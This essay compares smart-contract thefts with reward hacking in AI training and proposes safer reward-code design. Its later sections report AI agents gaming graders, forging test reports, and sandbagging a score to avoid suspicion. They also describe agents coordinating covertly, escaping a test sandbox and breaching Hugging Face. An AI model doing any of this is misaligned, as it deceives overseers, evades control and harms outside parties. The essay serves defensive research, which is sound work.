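A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that can carry out any computation. It has an endless tape of cells containing 0 or 1, a head over one cell, and a current mode. At each step, it follows a rule that depends on the mode and the symbol under the head. A contract can store the tape, the head's position and the mode in its records. The contract's only function applies one rule and ends, so it needs no loops or recursion. In this example, the last rule also pays out the contract's money.

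| Mode | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | Next mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | Right | B |
| A | 1 | 1 | Left | B |
| B | 0 | 1 | Left | A |
| B | 1 | 1 | Right | Pay the caller everything and stop |

If the tape starts with all zeros and the mode is A, the sixth call empties the contract. If the second rule instead moved the head right and left the mode as A, the contract would never pay out, however many times people called it.

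A person can work this out by hand for four rules. But a contract of this kind could contain the rules for any program, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. So no tool can determine, for every such contract, whether some sequence of calls empties it, even though each call is short and has a known limit on its computation.

This argument assumes unlimited storage, but real storage is finite, so a tool could in principle check every state. In practice there are far too many, since a tape of only 128 cells has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible arrangements. Researchers can still prove that a particular contract is safe, as they did with Scilla and Ethereum's deposit contract.

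Zilliqa users argued about this in a forum thread, *Create a Turing-complete contracts language*. One wrote that Scilla's inability to express every computation "IS the feature", because it had let developers write analysis tools. Another replied that no tool could check everything about a Scilla contract. For example, a contract might output another program's code, and no tool could always tell whether that program would stop. Both are right, because restricting a language can make some analyses easy without making every analysis possible.

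### The ALEX theft

ALEX is an exchange on Stacks that let anyone list a new token. A malicious token could contain any code, so the exchange tried to accept only contracts that matched an approved template. It asked for proof that a transaction deploying the approved code had entered a block. ALEX's *Analysis of June 6 Security Incident* (2025) describes how an attacker got around this check:

1. The attacker tried to deploy a harmless contract that matched the template but relied on a token that did not exist yet. The deployment failed, but the network still recorded the transaction in a block.
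2. The attacker deployed a malicious contract under the same name.
3. They created the missing token.
4. They applied for a listing and submitted the failed transaction as proof. ALEX's code confirmed that the transaction was in a block and approved the name, which now belonged to the malicious contract.
5. They used the approved contract to withdraw money from the exchange's pools.

The last step relied on Clarity's as-contract feature, which lets a contract make a call under its own identity instead of the user's. According to Halborn, a security firm, ALEX called the malicious token's transfer function this way, so the token's code could act as if it were the exchange's vault. OpenIntents' *Protecting escrows* (2021) had warned about this danger more than three years earlier, when the Catamaran swap service disabled swaps of arbitrary tokens because of it.

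ALEX put the loss at about $8.3 million, while Halborn included tokens missing from ALEX's list and put it at $16.18 million. They also disagree about the cause. ALEX blamed a limitation of Clarity, which gave contracts no reliable way to detect failed transactions. Halborn blamed the vault's access controls. Stacks Foundation's *Statement Regarding ALEX Incident on June 6th, 2025* (2025) attributed the loss to a mistake by ALEX, because the function ALEX relied on showed only that a transaction was in a block, not that it had succeeded. The foundation added that other exchanges on Stacks had avoided the problem.

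The foundation is right that ALEX accepted the wrong evidence, but ALEX has a point too. It needed to check whether the code under that name matched the template, and a Clarity contract had no built-in way to do that. A few months later, Stacks Foundation's *SIP-033 Update* (2025) proposed a function that identifies another contract's code by its hash. It also included a way for a contract to limit which assets a call may move, which would have let ALEX restrict a token's transfer function to moving only that token. Both features became available in November 2025, according to Stacks' *Clarity 4 is Now LIVE* (2025).

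Clarity's original protections made no difference to this theft because the attack didn't need an endless loop, an overflow or a second call to a function that was still running. The auditor CoinFabrik had reviewed the listing feature in February 2025, but Halborn says the recent audits didn't cover the older code that the attacker exploited.

### Zest and Velar

In April 2024, an attacker stole from Zest, the first lending platform on Stacks, soon after it opened. Behnke's *Month in Review* (2024) reports that the attacker inflated the value of their collateral to borrow more. International Business Times' *Over $2.4M Lost Last Week To Crypto Security Incidents* (2024) puts the loss at 324,000 STX, then worth about $897,000. Zest promised to repay it from its treasury, according to ChainCatcher's *Zest Protocol* (2024).

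In *Building on Bitcoin*, Kurhan, whose firm audits Clarity contracts, addressed how this could happen on a platform known for its safe language. Her answer was that security is hard and that developers need time to learn where a new platform is vulnerable. A more specific reason is that Zest, like bZx, lent too much because it valued the collateral wrongly, and a language can't determine what collateral is worth.

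Velar, a trading platform, had a similar problem in February 2026. Mezo (2026) reports that an attacker on Stacks exploited how Velar used the Pyth price oracle, and that a very similar attack followed on Mezo, another blockchain where Velar operated. Velar insisted that this "was not a smart contract hack", but liquidity providers were still affected.

### Cetus and the left shift

By far the largest loss involved Move, the language of the Sui and Aptos blockchains. Its designers also cared about safety, and its type system prevents a program from copying a token or losing one by accident. An attacker still took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on Sui, on 22 May 2025. BlockSec's *#1 Cetus Incident* (2026) calls this the largest DeFi theft of that year.

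Dedaub's *The Cetus AMM $200M Hack* (2025) traces the theft to the function that calculated how many tokens a liquidity provider had to deposit. The function multiplied two large numbers and shifted the product 64 bits to the left in a 256-bit integer. If the product is too large, the shift discards its leading bits.

The same mistake is easier to see in decimal. Suppose a counter holds four digits, and the program shifts a number one place to the left, multiplying it by 10. Numbers up to 999 are safe. But 1,001 should become 10,010, and the counter keeps only the last four digits, 0010. The program therefore has to reject any number above 999. Cetus's code had a check for this, but it did the equivalent of rejecting only numbers above 9,000.

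The attacker chose an amount of liquidity that put the product just over the real limit of 2¹⁹². By Dedaub's figures, the deposit should have been about 3 × 10²⁵ of the token's smallest units, but the contract required only one. The attacker then withdrew the liquidity as if they had paid for it, and in one such transaction kept about 5.7 million SUI, the blockchain's currency.

Move reverts a transaction if an addition or multiplication overflows, but not if a left shift does. Dedaub says this exception is normal in languages with checked arithmetic. If Cetus's programmers had multiplied by 2⁶⁴ instead of using a left shift, Move would have reverted the transaction and prevented the theft. In Michelson, integers have no size limit, so the shift would not have lost any digits.

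The faulty check was meant as a safety measure. In early 2023, the auditor OtterSec found a similar problem in an Aptos version of the code and recommended a checked shift. The developers introduced the wrong limit when they adapted the code for Sui. OtterSec and MoveBit missed it in their audits, and in April 2025 the auditor Zellic reported only minor observations. Cetus attributed the flaw to an open-source library, which may have been outside the scope of some of these reviews.

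### What the losses can and can't show

The incidents fall into different groups, depending on whether the language was designed to prevent the mistake.

| Incident | Language | Reported loss | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zest, April 2024 | Clarity | About $0.9 million | Wrong rule for valuing collateral |
| ALEX, May 2024 | Clarity | $4.3 million | Possibly a stolen key |
| Cetus, May 2025 | Move | About $223 million | Overflow, which Move only partly prevents |
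| ALEX, June 2025 | Clarity | $8.3 million or $16.18 million | Wrong rule for approving tokens |
| Velar, February 2026 | Clarity | – | Apparently a wrong rule for using prices |

Unchained reports that ALEX linked its 2024 loss to Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean hackers. The group often steals keys, which makes that explanation plausible but doesn't prove it.

None of the Clarity thefts in the table is known to have used reentrancy or overflow. The language blocks both by design, which is better evidence of protection against them than a handful of incidents. The table has no entries for Tezos or Zilliqa, but that doesn't show that Michelson and Scilla contracts are safer.

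Luck can also keep a small platform free of thefts for years. Suppose thefts happen at random, on average once a year for every $1 billion deposited, whatever the language. A platform with $100 million would then average one theft every ten years and have a 61% chance of going five years without one. The real chance is probably higher, because an attacker who has to learn an unfamiliar language would prefer a larger target. Low total losses on such a platform are therefore weak evidence about its language.

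Audit findings are more useful here because auditors look for flaws whether or not a thief would find them worth exploiting. *Zest Protocol v2 Security Review* (Apostolov, Barbatei and Silverologist, 2025) describes mistakes in the new version of Zest that Solidity programmers also make. Two were critical. One could have let an attacker use a flash loan to inflate the value of shares and drain a vault, and the other left repaid interest out of the accounts. The review also found shares rounded in the wrong direction, as Balancer's swaps had been, and a way to steal tokens by manipulating the share price.

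## Where the comparison with learning agents holds and where it fails

Clarity programmers make many of the same mistakes as Solidity programmers, which suggests that the mistakes come from the task as much as from the language. People who write reward code may therefore make the same mistakes. In an essay on 4 July 2016, 17 days after the theft from The DAO, Buterin argued that cryptoeconomics (the design of incentives for blockchains) and AI safety face fundamentally the same problem of governing a complex, clever system with a simple one that is hard to change once it exists.

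His AI example was a superintelligent machine told to cure cancer. It might conclude that killing everyone first is the most reliable way, and if its designers ruled that out, it might freeze everyone instead. His blockchain example was The DAO's splitting function. He admitted that the problems differ in scale. In his terms, AI safety is about agents with an IQ of 150 trying to control agents with an IQ of 6,000, while cryptoeconomics is about agents with an IQ of 5 trying to control agents with an IQ of 150.

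*From Asimov’s Laws to Ethereum’s Protocol* (2023), the programme of a workshop on crypto and AI alignment, opens with Buterin's question. One speaker, *Clockwork Finance* co-author Phil Daian, proposed using cryptocurrencies as a realistic and extremely hostile environment for testing theories about how agents behave.

A shared problem doesn't by itself tell anyone what to expect from reward code. That takes a more definite argument:

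1. Smart contracts and reward code both pay automatically for whatever passes their checks.
2. Both face a search for payment that ignores what the author intended.
3. Exploits of contracts therefore predict failures of reward code.

Comparing smart contracts with learning agents could help predict which mistakes to expect in the agents' objectives, or how often those mistakes will do damage. Predicting how often requires the two cases to be much more alike, because frequency depends on who is searching for mistakes, how they search and what stops them.

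The premise that payment is automatic mostly holds. But Buterin's description of a system that is hard to change fits contracts better than reward code, which a developer can usually edit at any time. Some graders are language models that judge an answer instead of applying a fixed rule. A contract also pays out something its recipient can spend, whereas a reward has no use outside training.

### Finding a flaw by reading or by accident

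Neither attackers nor learned policies are guided by the designer's intent, but attackers usually know what it is. The Bonzo Lend attacker, for instance, knew what the SAUCE tokens were really worth. Attackers can also read the published code and rehearse on a private copy of the blockchain.

A policy in ordinary reinforcement learning has only the reward it receives for each attempt, so it has to stumble on a flaw before training can reinforce the behaviour that exploits it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the general point that exploration determines which behaviours the reward function ever gets to evaluate. If one attempt in a million happens to exploit a flaw, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

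1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

That is about 10% for 100,000 attempts and 95% for 3 million. Someone who can read the code might need only one.

Trial and error also works better on flaws that reward partial success. In CoastRunners, the agent earned points for each target it hit, so it could find a slightly better route and improve it from there. The forged price at Bonzo could not be reached by gradual improvement, because an almost valid signature earns nothing. FlashSyn's search for call sequences had the same difficulty. A policy that learns by trial and error is therefore more likely to find something like the wash trading on LooksRare, where every fake trade earned a little more, than an attack that needs one exact input.

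### What a success changes

Once a thief has drained a contract, there is no money left to take, but a learning agent can keep collecting reward from the same exploit, and each success makes its policy more likely to repeat it. Suppose that in each round of training, the odds of a behaviour are multiplied by its average reward divided by that of the alternative. If an exploit earns a reward of 1 and doing the task as intended earns 0.5, the odds of the exploit double every round. A policy that uses the exploit once in a thousand attempts will use it about half the time after ten rounds, and 99.9% of the time after twenty. Real training algorithms don't follow this rule exactly, but they do make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

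Attackers also learn from success, and bZx lost money to exploits twice in one week. But bZx was not training its attackers for later use, whereas a developer who trains a policy on a flawed reward may release that policy as a product, with whatever habits it has learned.

Developers of learning agents have an advantage over contract developers because they run the search themselves. They can record every attempt, correct the reward, discard the policy and train again from an earlier copy. Ethereum did something similar when it reversed the DAO theft, but only once and over strong objections. Most contract losses are final unless the thief returns the money or somebody freezes it.

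This advantage depends on someone noticing the problem. People usually notice missing money, though at Ronin it took days. A hacked reward can be harder to notice because it produces a high score, just as successful training does.

### Choice of targets and fear of prosecution

Attackers choose among thousands of contracts and pass over those that hold little money, which helps explain why they have exploited so few of the contracts that tools flag as vulnerable. A policy doesn't choose its tasks, and training pushes it toward a higher score on every task the developers include, even if the flaw in one of them would matter to nobody.

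Suppose each program has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that a search would find. An attacker who can examine 1,000 contracts will almost certainly find at least one, while a policy trained on a single reward has a 1% chance of finding one. But developers now train language models on many tasks at once, and with 500 tasks, each with its own reward code, the chance of at least one such flaw is over 99%.

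Some people who could rob a contract are also deterred by the threat of prison, which the man convicted of the Uranium theft may face. That threat has no effect on a training algorithm, though a court can punish a developer for what a model does. Contract losses therefore come from a search for exploits that the law has reduced by an unknown amount.

These differences bias the estimate in opposite directions. Attackers have better information and can pick the weakest target, while training searches every target and is unaffected by the risk of arrest. The number of thefts per contract therefore can't be used to estimate the number of reward hacks per training run.

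### Models that reason about their graders

The objection about exploration applies best to an agent like the one in CoastRunners, which had no earlier training on boats or scores. A language model is trained on text about software tests and reward hacking before its reinforcement learning begins. If that training raises the chance of trying a certain trick on each attempt from one in a million to one in a hundred, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of finding it.

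In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether models act on beliefs about their grader, the automated process that scores their output. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that changing those beliefs changes its behaviour. When the grader rewards what the developer intended, ordinary observation can't reveal reward-seeking, because a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves just like one that pursues the developer's aim.

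The researchers therefore made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then got a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The researchers ran the experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in one training run.

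| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version might simply have been more easily influenced by documents. To check this, the researchers used 14 coding tests and documents about harmless preferences, such as quotation mark style. Between early and late training, the models sided increasingly with the grader over users or developers. The effect changed much less when the documents set two other authorities against each other. This is good evidence that training made the grader in particular more important to the models. But the strength of the trend varied from test to test, and the run included no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

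Some models reason this way without any invented documents. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, which describes a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The boat in CoastRunners did nothing comparable. OpenAI says that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations.

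*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to replicate the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was a course project on a single model, and Olmo's training may differ from o3's in ways that matter, but the result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking.

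### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when reward-seeking should spread. It divides a model's attempts into those where the model reasons about reward and those where it just does the task. Either approach can eventually earn a perfect score. Training makes the higher-scoring approach more common, and the approach that gets more practice improves faster. On a single task, reward-seeking can win because it scores better from the start or because it improves quickly enough to catch up.

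When an agent trains on many tasks, lessons from one carry over to others. If a tenth of what it learns on each task carries over to each of the others, a habit that is useful on 101 tasks improves 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11 times as fast as it would on one. A trick that works on only one task gets no such help. According to the post, more varied training favours reward-seeking if reward-seeking scores better on average than the direct skills and carries over at least as well.

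Those conditions may not hold. The toy model also assumes that getting better at doing a task directly does not improve attempts that reason about reward, which the post calls unrealistic. A model can earn high reward without any concept of reward, for example by memorizing a good action for every situation.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) replaces the toy model with a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it against actual training runs. It also predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of compute, favours strategies that work across tasks, such as seeking reward.

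If this is right, the difference in targets shrinks. A thief who understands price oracles can try the same idea on hundreds of lenders, and a model trained on hundreds of tasks can learn to look for what each task's grader checks. Developers often add tasks to make a model's abilities more general, which could also make its cheating more general.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a restricted test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was measuring how well the models could exploit software, with some safeguards turned off. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not planned to release. In each task, an agent had to retrieve a hidden answer by exploiting a program. Of the 898 tasks,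 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may have had no solution.

Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages and began looking for answers elsewhere. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among those 198. OpenAI says attempts to cheat by looking up solutions were a primary cause of the intrusion. Its later review found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced it. OpenAI says this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the test.

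Outsiders have not fully checked that explanation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the research firms METR and Redwood Research to analyse the incident but limited the analysis to the events of 7 to 13 July. The training took place earlier, so the account of how the habit developed depends mainly on OpenAI's own data.

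The agents behaved more like contract attackers than the boat did. Some read the test's published paper and grading code, which required both the right answer and the intended method of finding it. Most agents had already gotten the answer by cheating, but many kept trying to exploit Hugging Face for days because they believed the answer alone wouldn't be enough.

But OpenAI was using a different version of the grader that did not check the method, so the extra effort gained them nothing. Someone who reads a contract on Ethereum could hardly make this mistake, because the code on the ledger is the code that runs. A developer, by contrast, can keep a grader private or change it without notice. As the incident shows, an agent that is wrong about its grader can still do as much damage as one that is right.

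Retraining can't undo that damage either. OpenAI paused its training runs, but Hugging Face still had intruders in its servers and lost some private data. The argument that a bad reward is easier to correct than a bad contract applies only while the consequences stay inside the training environment.

OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not understand how serious this was. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI says the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

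### Differences that remain

The objection that a policy must find flaws blindly is weaker for recent models, but the developer still controls the search. No contract author can read a thief's plans in advance, whereas OpenAI had a written record of its agents' reasoning and could have stopped them at any point. That record is useful only if somebody checks it and it reflects what the model is doing. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model can act on beliefs about its grader without mentioning those beliefs.

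Developers can also influence how a model behaves when it finds a flaw, whereas a contract's developers can't make its attackers more honest. Some agents in the July incident recognized the activity as unethical and refused to take part. In a later test, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. These restraints can discourage models from exploiting flaws, somewhat as the law discourages people, but in July they failed to stop the other agents.

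The most important difference is still that training changes the agent, and this becomes a bigger problem as the agent reasons better. Fixing a flaw in a contract stops the old attack, whatever the attacker wanted, but when a developer corrects a reward, a reward-seeking model may learn only that this particular check has changed. Højmark and colleagues point out that training can't penalize reward-seeking in a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward.

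The comparison helps predict what kinds of flaw to expect, such as checks that measure the wrong thing or rely on an input the agent can change. It doesn't show how often models will exploit these flaws, and a corrected reward is weaker evidence of safety than a corrected contract.

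## What the record suggests for writing reward code

A few lines of reward code can contain several of the flaws that have cost contracts money. Suppose a developer wants to train a coding agent to repair a calendar library. The library passes six of its ten tests, and the test run takes 100 seconds. The developer decides to pay for passing tests, for speed and for progress along the way:

```
function reward(episode):
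    total = 0

    # Progress: 3 points for each test that starts passing
    for edit in episode.edits:
        gained = edit.passing_after - edit.passing_before
        if gained > 0:
            total = total + 3 * gained

    report = read_file("/work/report.json")

    # Tests: 10 points for each pass in the report
    for line in report.lines:
        if line.result == "pass":
            total = total + 10

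    # Speed: up to 40 points for beating the original time
    total = total + 40 * (1 - report.seconds / 100)

    return total
```

An agent that fixes the four bugs without changing the speed earns 12 points for progress and 100 for tests, for a total of 112. Four other approaches earn more points.

| What the agent does | Points |
|---|---|
| Writes its own report, with ten passes and a time of zero | 140, with the library untouched |
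| Runs one passing test 100 times, adding a line to the report each time | 1,000 from that test alone |
| Fixes the bugs, then deletes time-zone support, which has one test and takes 30% of the running time | 112 − 10 + 12 = 114 |
| Breaks and repairs the same test 50 times | 150 for progress alone |

Contract developers have practices that address each of these problems. Researchers have tested some of these practices on graders, but the evidence for others comes only from contracts.

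| Contract practice | Use in this example | Basis for applying it to reward code |
|---|---|---|
| Protected inputs | Forged report | Experiments on graders |
| Invariants written apart from the code | Repeated test | Experiments on graders |
| Analysis of terms together | Deleted feature | Inferred from contracts |
| No profit from a round trip | Progress loop | Mathematical proof |
| Caps and delays | Limiting the damage from any flaw | Mostly inferred from contracts |
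| Paid search for flaws | Flaws the developer missed | Experiments on graders |
| Restricted language | Forged report and repeated test | Inferred from contracts |

### Protected inputs

Letting the agent edit the test report file is like letting a borrower edit a price oracle. The developer can fix this by running the tests in a separate container, an isolated environment the agent can't reach, and copying in only the library's source files.

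Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, measured how much this helps on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a collection of command-line jobs for agents. They told Claude Opus 5 to get full marks without doing the task, and its success depended on what else they gave it.

| What the attacker had | Successful attacks, original grader | Successful attacks, isolated grader |
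|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 69.9% | 30.1% |
| Descriptions of known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% |
| The grader's source code | 99.3% | 96.1% |

Isolation stopped most of the known tricks but almost none of the attacks by a model that could read the code. The agent's program still has to run inside the isolated container, where it can interfere with the tests. In one task, the tests used a function to compare results, and the attacker replaced that function with one that did nothing.

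Timing has the same weakness. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes it in KernelBench, a benchmark in which agents write fast programs for graphics chips. A submission could replace Python's timer with one that always returned zero, which made any program look infinitely fast. The calendar developer should therefore time the library from outside the process it runs in.

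### Invariants written apart from the code

For the repeated test, the useful invariant is that each test contributes at most 10 points, however often it runs. A solver would quickly find a report that violates it by listing two passes for the same test. The developer can then fix the code by checking a fixed list of ten test names instead of counting lines.

A weaker invariant, that test points never exceed 100, would miss part of the problem. A report with one pass for each of the six working tests and four repeats would satisfy it and give the agent full marks while four tests still failed. Certora's proofs about Balancer were correct but had a similar gap, because they did not cover the price of a swap.

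In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) found that a grader developers use for training does not check for duplicate payment requests. AppWorld simulates everyday phone apps, and one of its tasks is to send payment requests to coworkers who still owe money for a dinner. The correct solution sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last one, so one coworker got two, and the tests still passed. This is the reverse of the calendar example, because the grader gives one reward for an action done twice, but in both cases nobody specified the correct number.

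The graders accepted duplicates in all six tasks built from two templates. With one count check added per template, they rejected all six duplicates and still accepted every correct solution. Isolating the grader would not have helped, because the duplicates never touch it. Abrich chose the changes after reading the graders' code, so the results don't show how common such gaps are.

Someone also has to write the invariants without copying the code's mistakes. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) had one AI agent write a formal description of the intended behaviour from the task description and the existing program, without seeing the tests. Another agent translated the tests into the same formal language. The proof checker Lean was then used to check whether any program could satisfy both.

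The researchers tried this on real programming tasks whose tests they had changed to contradict the description. The best model produced a proof of the contradiction for 51.1% of them. These proofs are reliable only if the translations are faithful, and a manual check found that 52 of 60 were. One agent given a corrupted test removed a defence against hijacked login sessions, which the task had explicitly asked it to keep, because the test would not pass otherwise.

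But SpecGuard checks for contradictions between the tests and the description, not for gaps in the tests. If the calendar library had no test for time zones, the tests would not contradict a description that required time zone support, since a correct library would satisfy both. The agent could then delete the feature without failing any test.

### Terms that are sensible alone

The test points and the speed points each have a clear purpose. The developer knows that speed points alone would reward an empty program, and relies on the test points to prevent that. But the two terms together put a price on every feature. If a feature has k tests and takes a share f of the running time, deleting it pays when

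40 × f > 10 × k.

A feature with one test is worth deleting if it takes more than a quarter of the running time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns more generally that each term added to guide learning gives a policy something new to exploit.

MEV non-interference asks whether other contracts can increase the loss from a new one. A similar question for reward code is whether a change that lowers the test score can ever raise the total. In the original function it can. The developer can prevent this by paying for speed only when every test passes:

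```
function final_reward(passed, seconds):
    # passed is a list of ten true/false values
    if count_true(passed) < 10:
        return 10 * count_true(passed)
    saved = clamp(1 - seconds / 100, 0, 1)
    return 100 + 40 * saved
```

Any library that fails a test now scores at most 90 points, and any library that passes them all scores at least 100. A solver can prove this for every possible input. But an agent that can't fix the last bug no longer has any reason to make the library faster.

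It also doesn't protect features without tests, and tests often miss the loss of a feature. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 873 solutions that developers had used to train a coding agent because the solutions passed the tests. Of these, 19.4% gave a different answer from the reference solution on a case that the task description covered. Some differences were harmless, and an AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the solutions wrong. One loaded only 400 of the 589 language modules it should have. Another dropped the security checks from a login service.

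*Veritas* (2026) tested graders more directly, by removing one block of changes from a correct solution. In DeepSWE, another set of programming tasks, 36 of 106 graders still gave full marks. Both results suggest that test points alone do little to stop agents from deleting features, though neither shows that speed rewards cause such deletions.

### Round trips that earn nothing

The progress bonus rewards gains but doesn't penalize losses. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* describes a 1998 experiment with the same flaw. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

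An AMM must likewise prevent traders from profiting by trading one way and back again. In a constant-product pool, the net ETH a trader has paid in equals the change in the pool's ETH reserve, so it is zero once that reserve returns to its starting level. The WBTC reserve is then back at its starting level too, so the trader has gained nothing, ignoring fees and rounding errors.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave reward designers an equivalent rule, called potential-based shaping. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state s. In the calendar example, it could be 3 times the number of passing tests. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

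γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ, the discount factor, is how much a reward keeps of its value for each step the agent has to wait. If γ = 1, a loop that starts and ends at s₀ earns

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s₀) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = 0.

Around a complete loop, every potential is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. Breaking a test now loses 3 points and repairing it earns 3. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a loop can still earn reward, so the guarantee covers only the complete loop. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) compare potentials to those in physics, where the energy needed to move an object between two points doesn't depend on the route.

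If γ is below 1, later bonuses count for less and no longer cancel exactly. After T steps, the discounted total is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

so a loop earns −(1 − γ^T) × Φ(s₀). With γ = 0.9 and six passing tests, the potential is 18, and breaking and repairing a test loses 3.42 points. But suppose the developer defines the potential as −3 times the number of failing tests. It then starts at −12, and the same loop gains 2.28 points.

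The loop also delays every later bonus, which cancels this gain. If the potential is zero when the episode ends, the bonuses always add up to −Φ(s₀), here 12 points. An agent that starts with the loop gets 2.28 points from it and 0.81 × 12 = 9.72 afterwards, which also adds up to 12. Since the total is the same for every policy, the bonuses can't change which policy is best. Ng and his co-authors also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other form of bonus guarantees this.

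The guarantee preserves the best policy even if the rest of the reward is flawed, so it wouldn't help against a forged report. It also doesn't cover what happens during learning. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) describes an agent crossing a grid with lava in it, with a negative potential based on distance. When the agent is halfway to the goal, its best forward step earns a bonus of at most 0.12, while stepping into the lava earns 0.5 because death ends the episode and raises the potential to zero.

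In the calendar example, an agent with four failing tests could give up and immediately collect 12 points. That doesn't change the best policy, but an agent early in training might learn to quit. Adding 30 to the potential makes it 3 times the number of passing tests again. The agent would then lose 18 points by giving up, and the ranking of complete policies would stay the same.

Language models also collect rewards for progress they haven't made. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that models rewarded for each step of reasoning added unnecessary steps. Limiting the reward for each step and rewarding differences between steps kept the total bounded and reduced the problem.

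### Caps, delays and audits

A simpler repair for the progress loop is to award the bonus for each test only the first time it passes. This caps the total bonus at 30 points for ten tests. But as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes, one-time bonuses can still change which behaviour an agent prefers. An agent could make a test pass, collect the 3 points and then break it permanently.

Caps also protect against absurd inputs. In the original function, a report with a time of −1,000 seconds would earn 440 points for speed, but the clamp in the revised function limits this to 40. In KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues' attacker slowed down the program used for comparison and got a reported speedup of 93,862 times. A cap on plausible speedups would have rejected that result.

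However, a cap is less useful in training than in a contract. A withdrawal limit that stops 90% of a theft saves 90% of the money. Training reinforces whatever scores higher, so a cheat that scores 140 points can replace honest work that scores 112, much as a cheat that scores 1,000 can.

Returning to an earlier copy of a model is a closer equivalent to a delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of reward hacking. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged over 10% of the tasks for problems such as exploitable rewards or broken tests. Human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some earlier warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that these checks prevented worse behaviour, but it had no comparable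 model trained without them. It trained a separate model on 80 flawed tasks, and in simulations that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems.

A developer can also check a random sample of results before rewarding them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small language model had to replace a sequence of digits, but the grader checked only the last two. Training raised the reward while the share of correct answers fell. When the researchers audited a quarter of the accepted answers and corrected the training accordingly, 95.2% of answers ended up correct, compared with 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer. The auditor always knew the right answer, but a developer may not know it for a real programming task.

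### Paying for attacks before training starts

Contract projects pay outsiders to report flaws, and a developer can pay for computing time to do the same. Zeng and colleagues automated the process with GPT-5.6-Luna, a weaker model than the ones they later used to test the graders:

1. A "hacker" agent reads the grader's code and tries to get full marks without doing the task.
2. A "fixer" agent changes the grader to block the attack.
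3. Other checks confirm that the new grader still accepts known solutions and that a fresh agent can still solve the task.
4. The hacker attacks the repaired grader, for up to 15 rounds.

The loop reduced Opus 5's success rate against isolated graders from 30.1% to 12.1%. When Opus 5 could read the grader's code, its success rate fell from 96.1% to 63.1%, which is still very high. Collecting up to 15 attacks and repairing each grader only once left that rate at 83.3%, so repetition mattered. Without the checks in the third step, the share of attempts in which Opus 5 solved the task honestly and passed fell from 91.2% to 71.2%, because the fixer had blocked legitimate solutions.

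These results suggest showing the grader's code to the hired attackers but hiding it from the agent being trained. A contract developer can't choose who sees the code on a public blockchain.

The number of flaws a search finds also depends on the model used. Rajan attacked 49 programming tasks and found that 22.4% accepted a wrong solution from Claude Sonnet 4. With the newer Sonnet 5.5, this rose to 57.8%, or 32.0% if the model had not seen part of the correct solution. If this year's model finds no flaws, that is therefore only limited evidence that next year's model won't find any. Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking in training gets harder as models advance.

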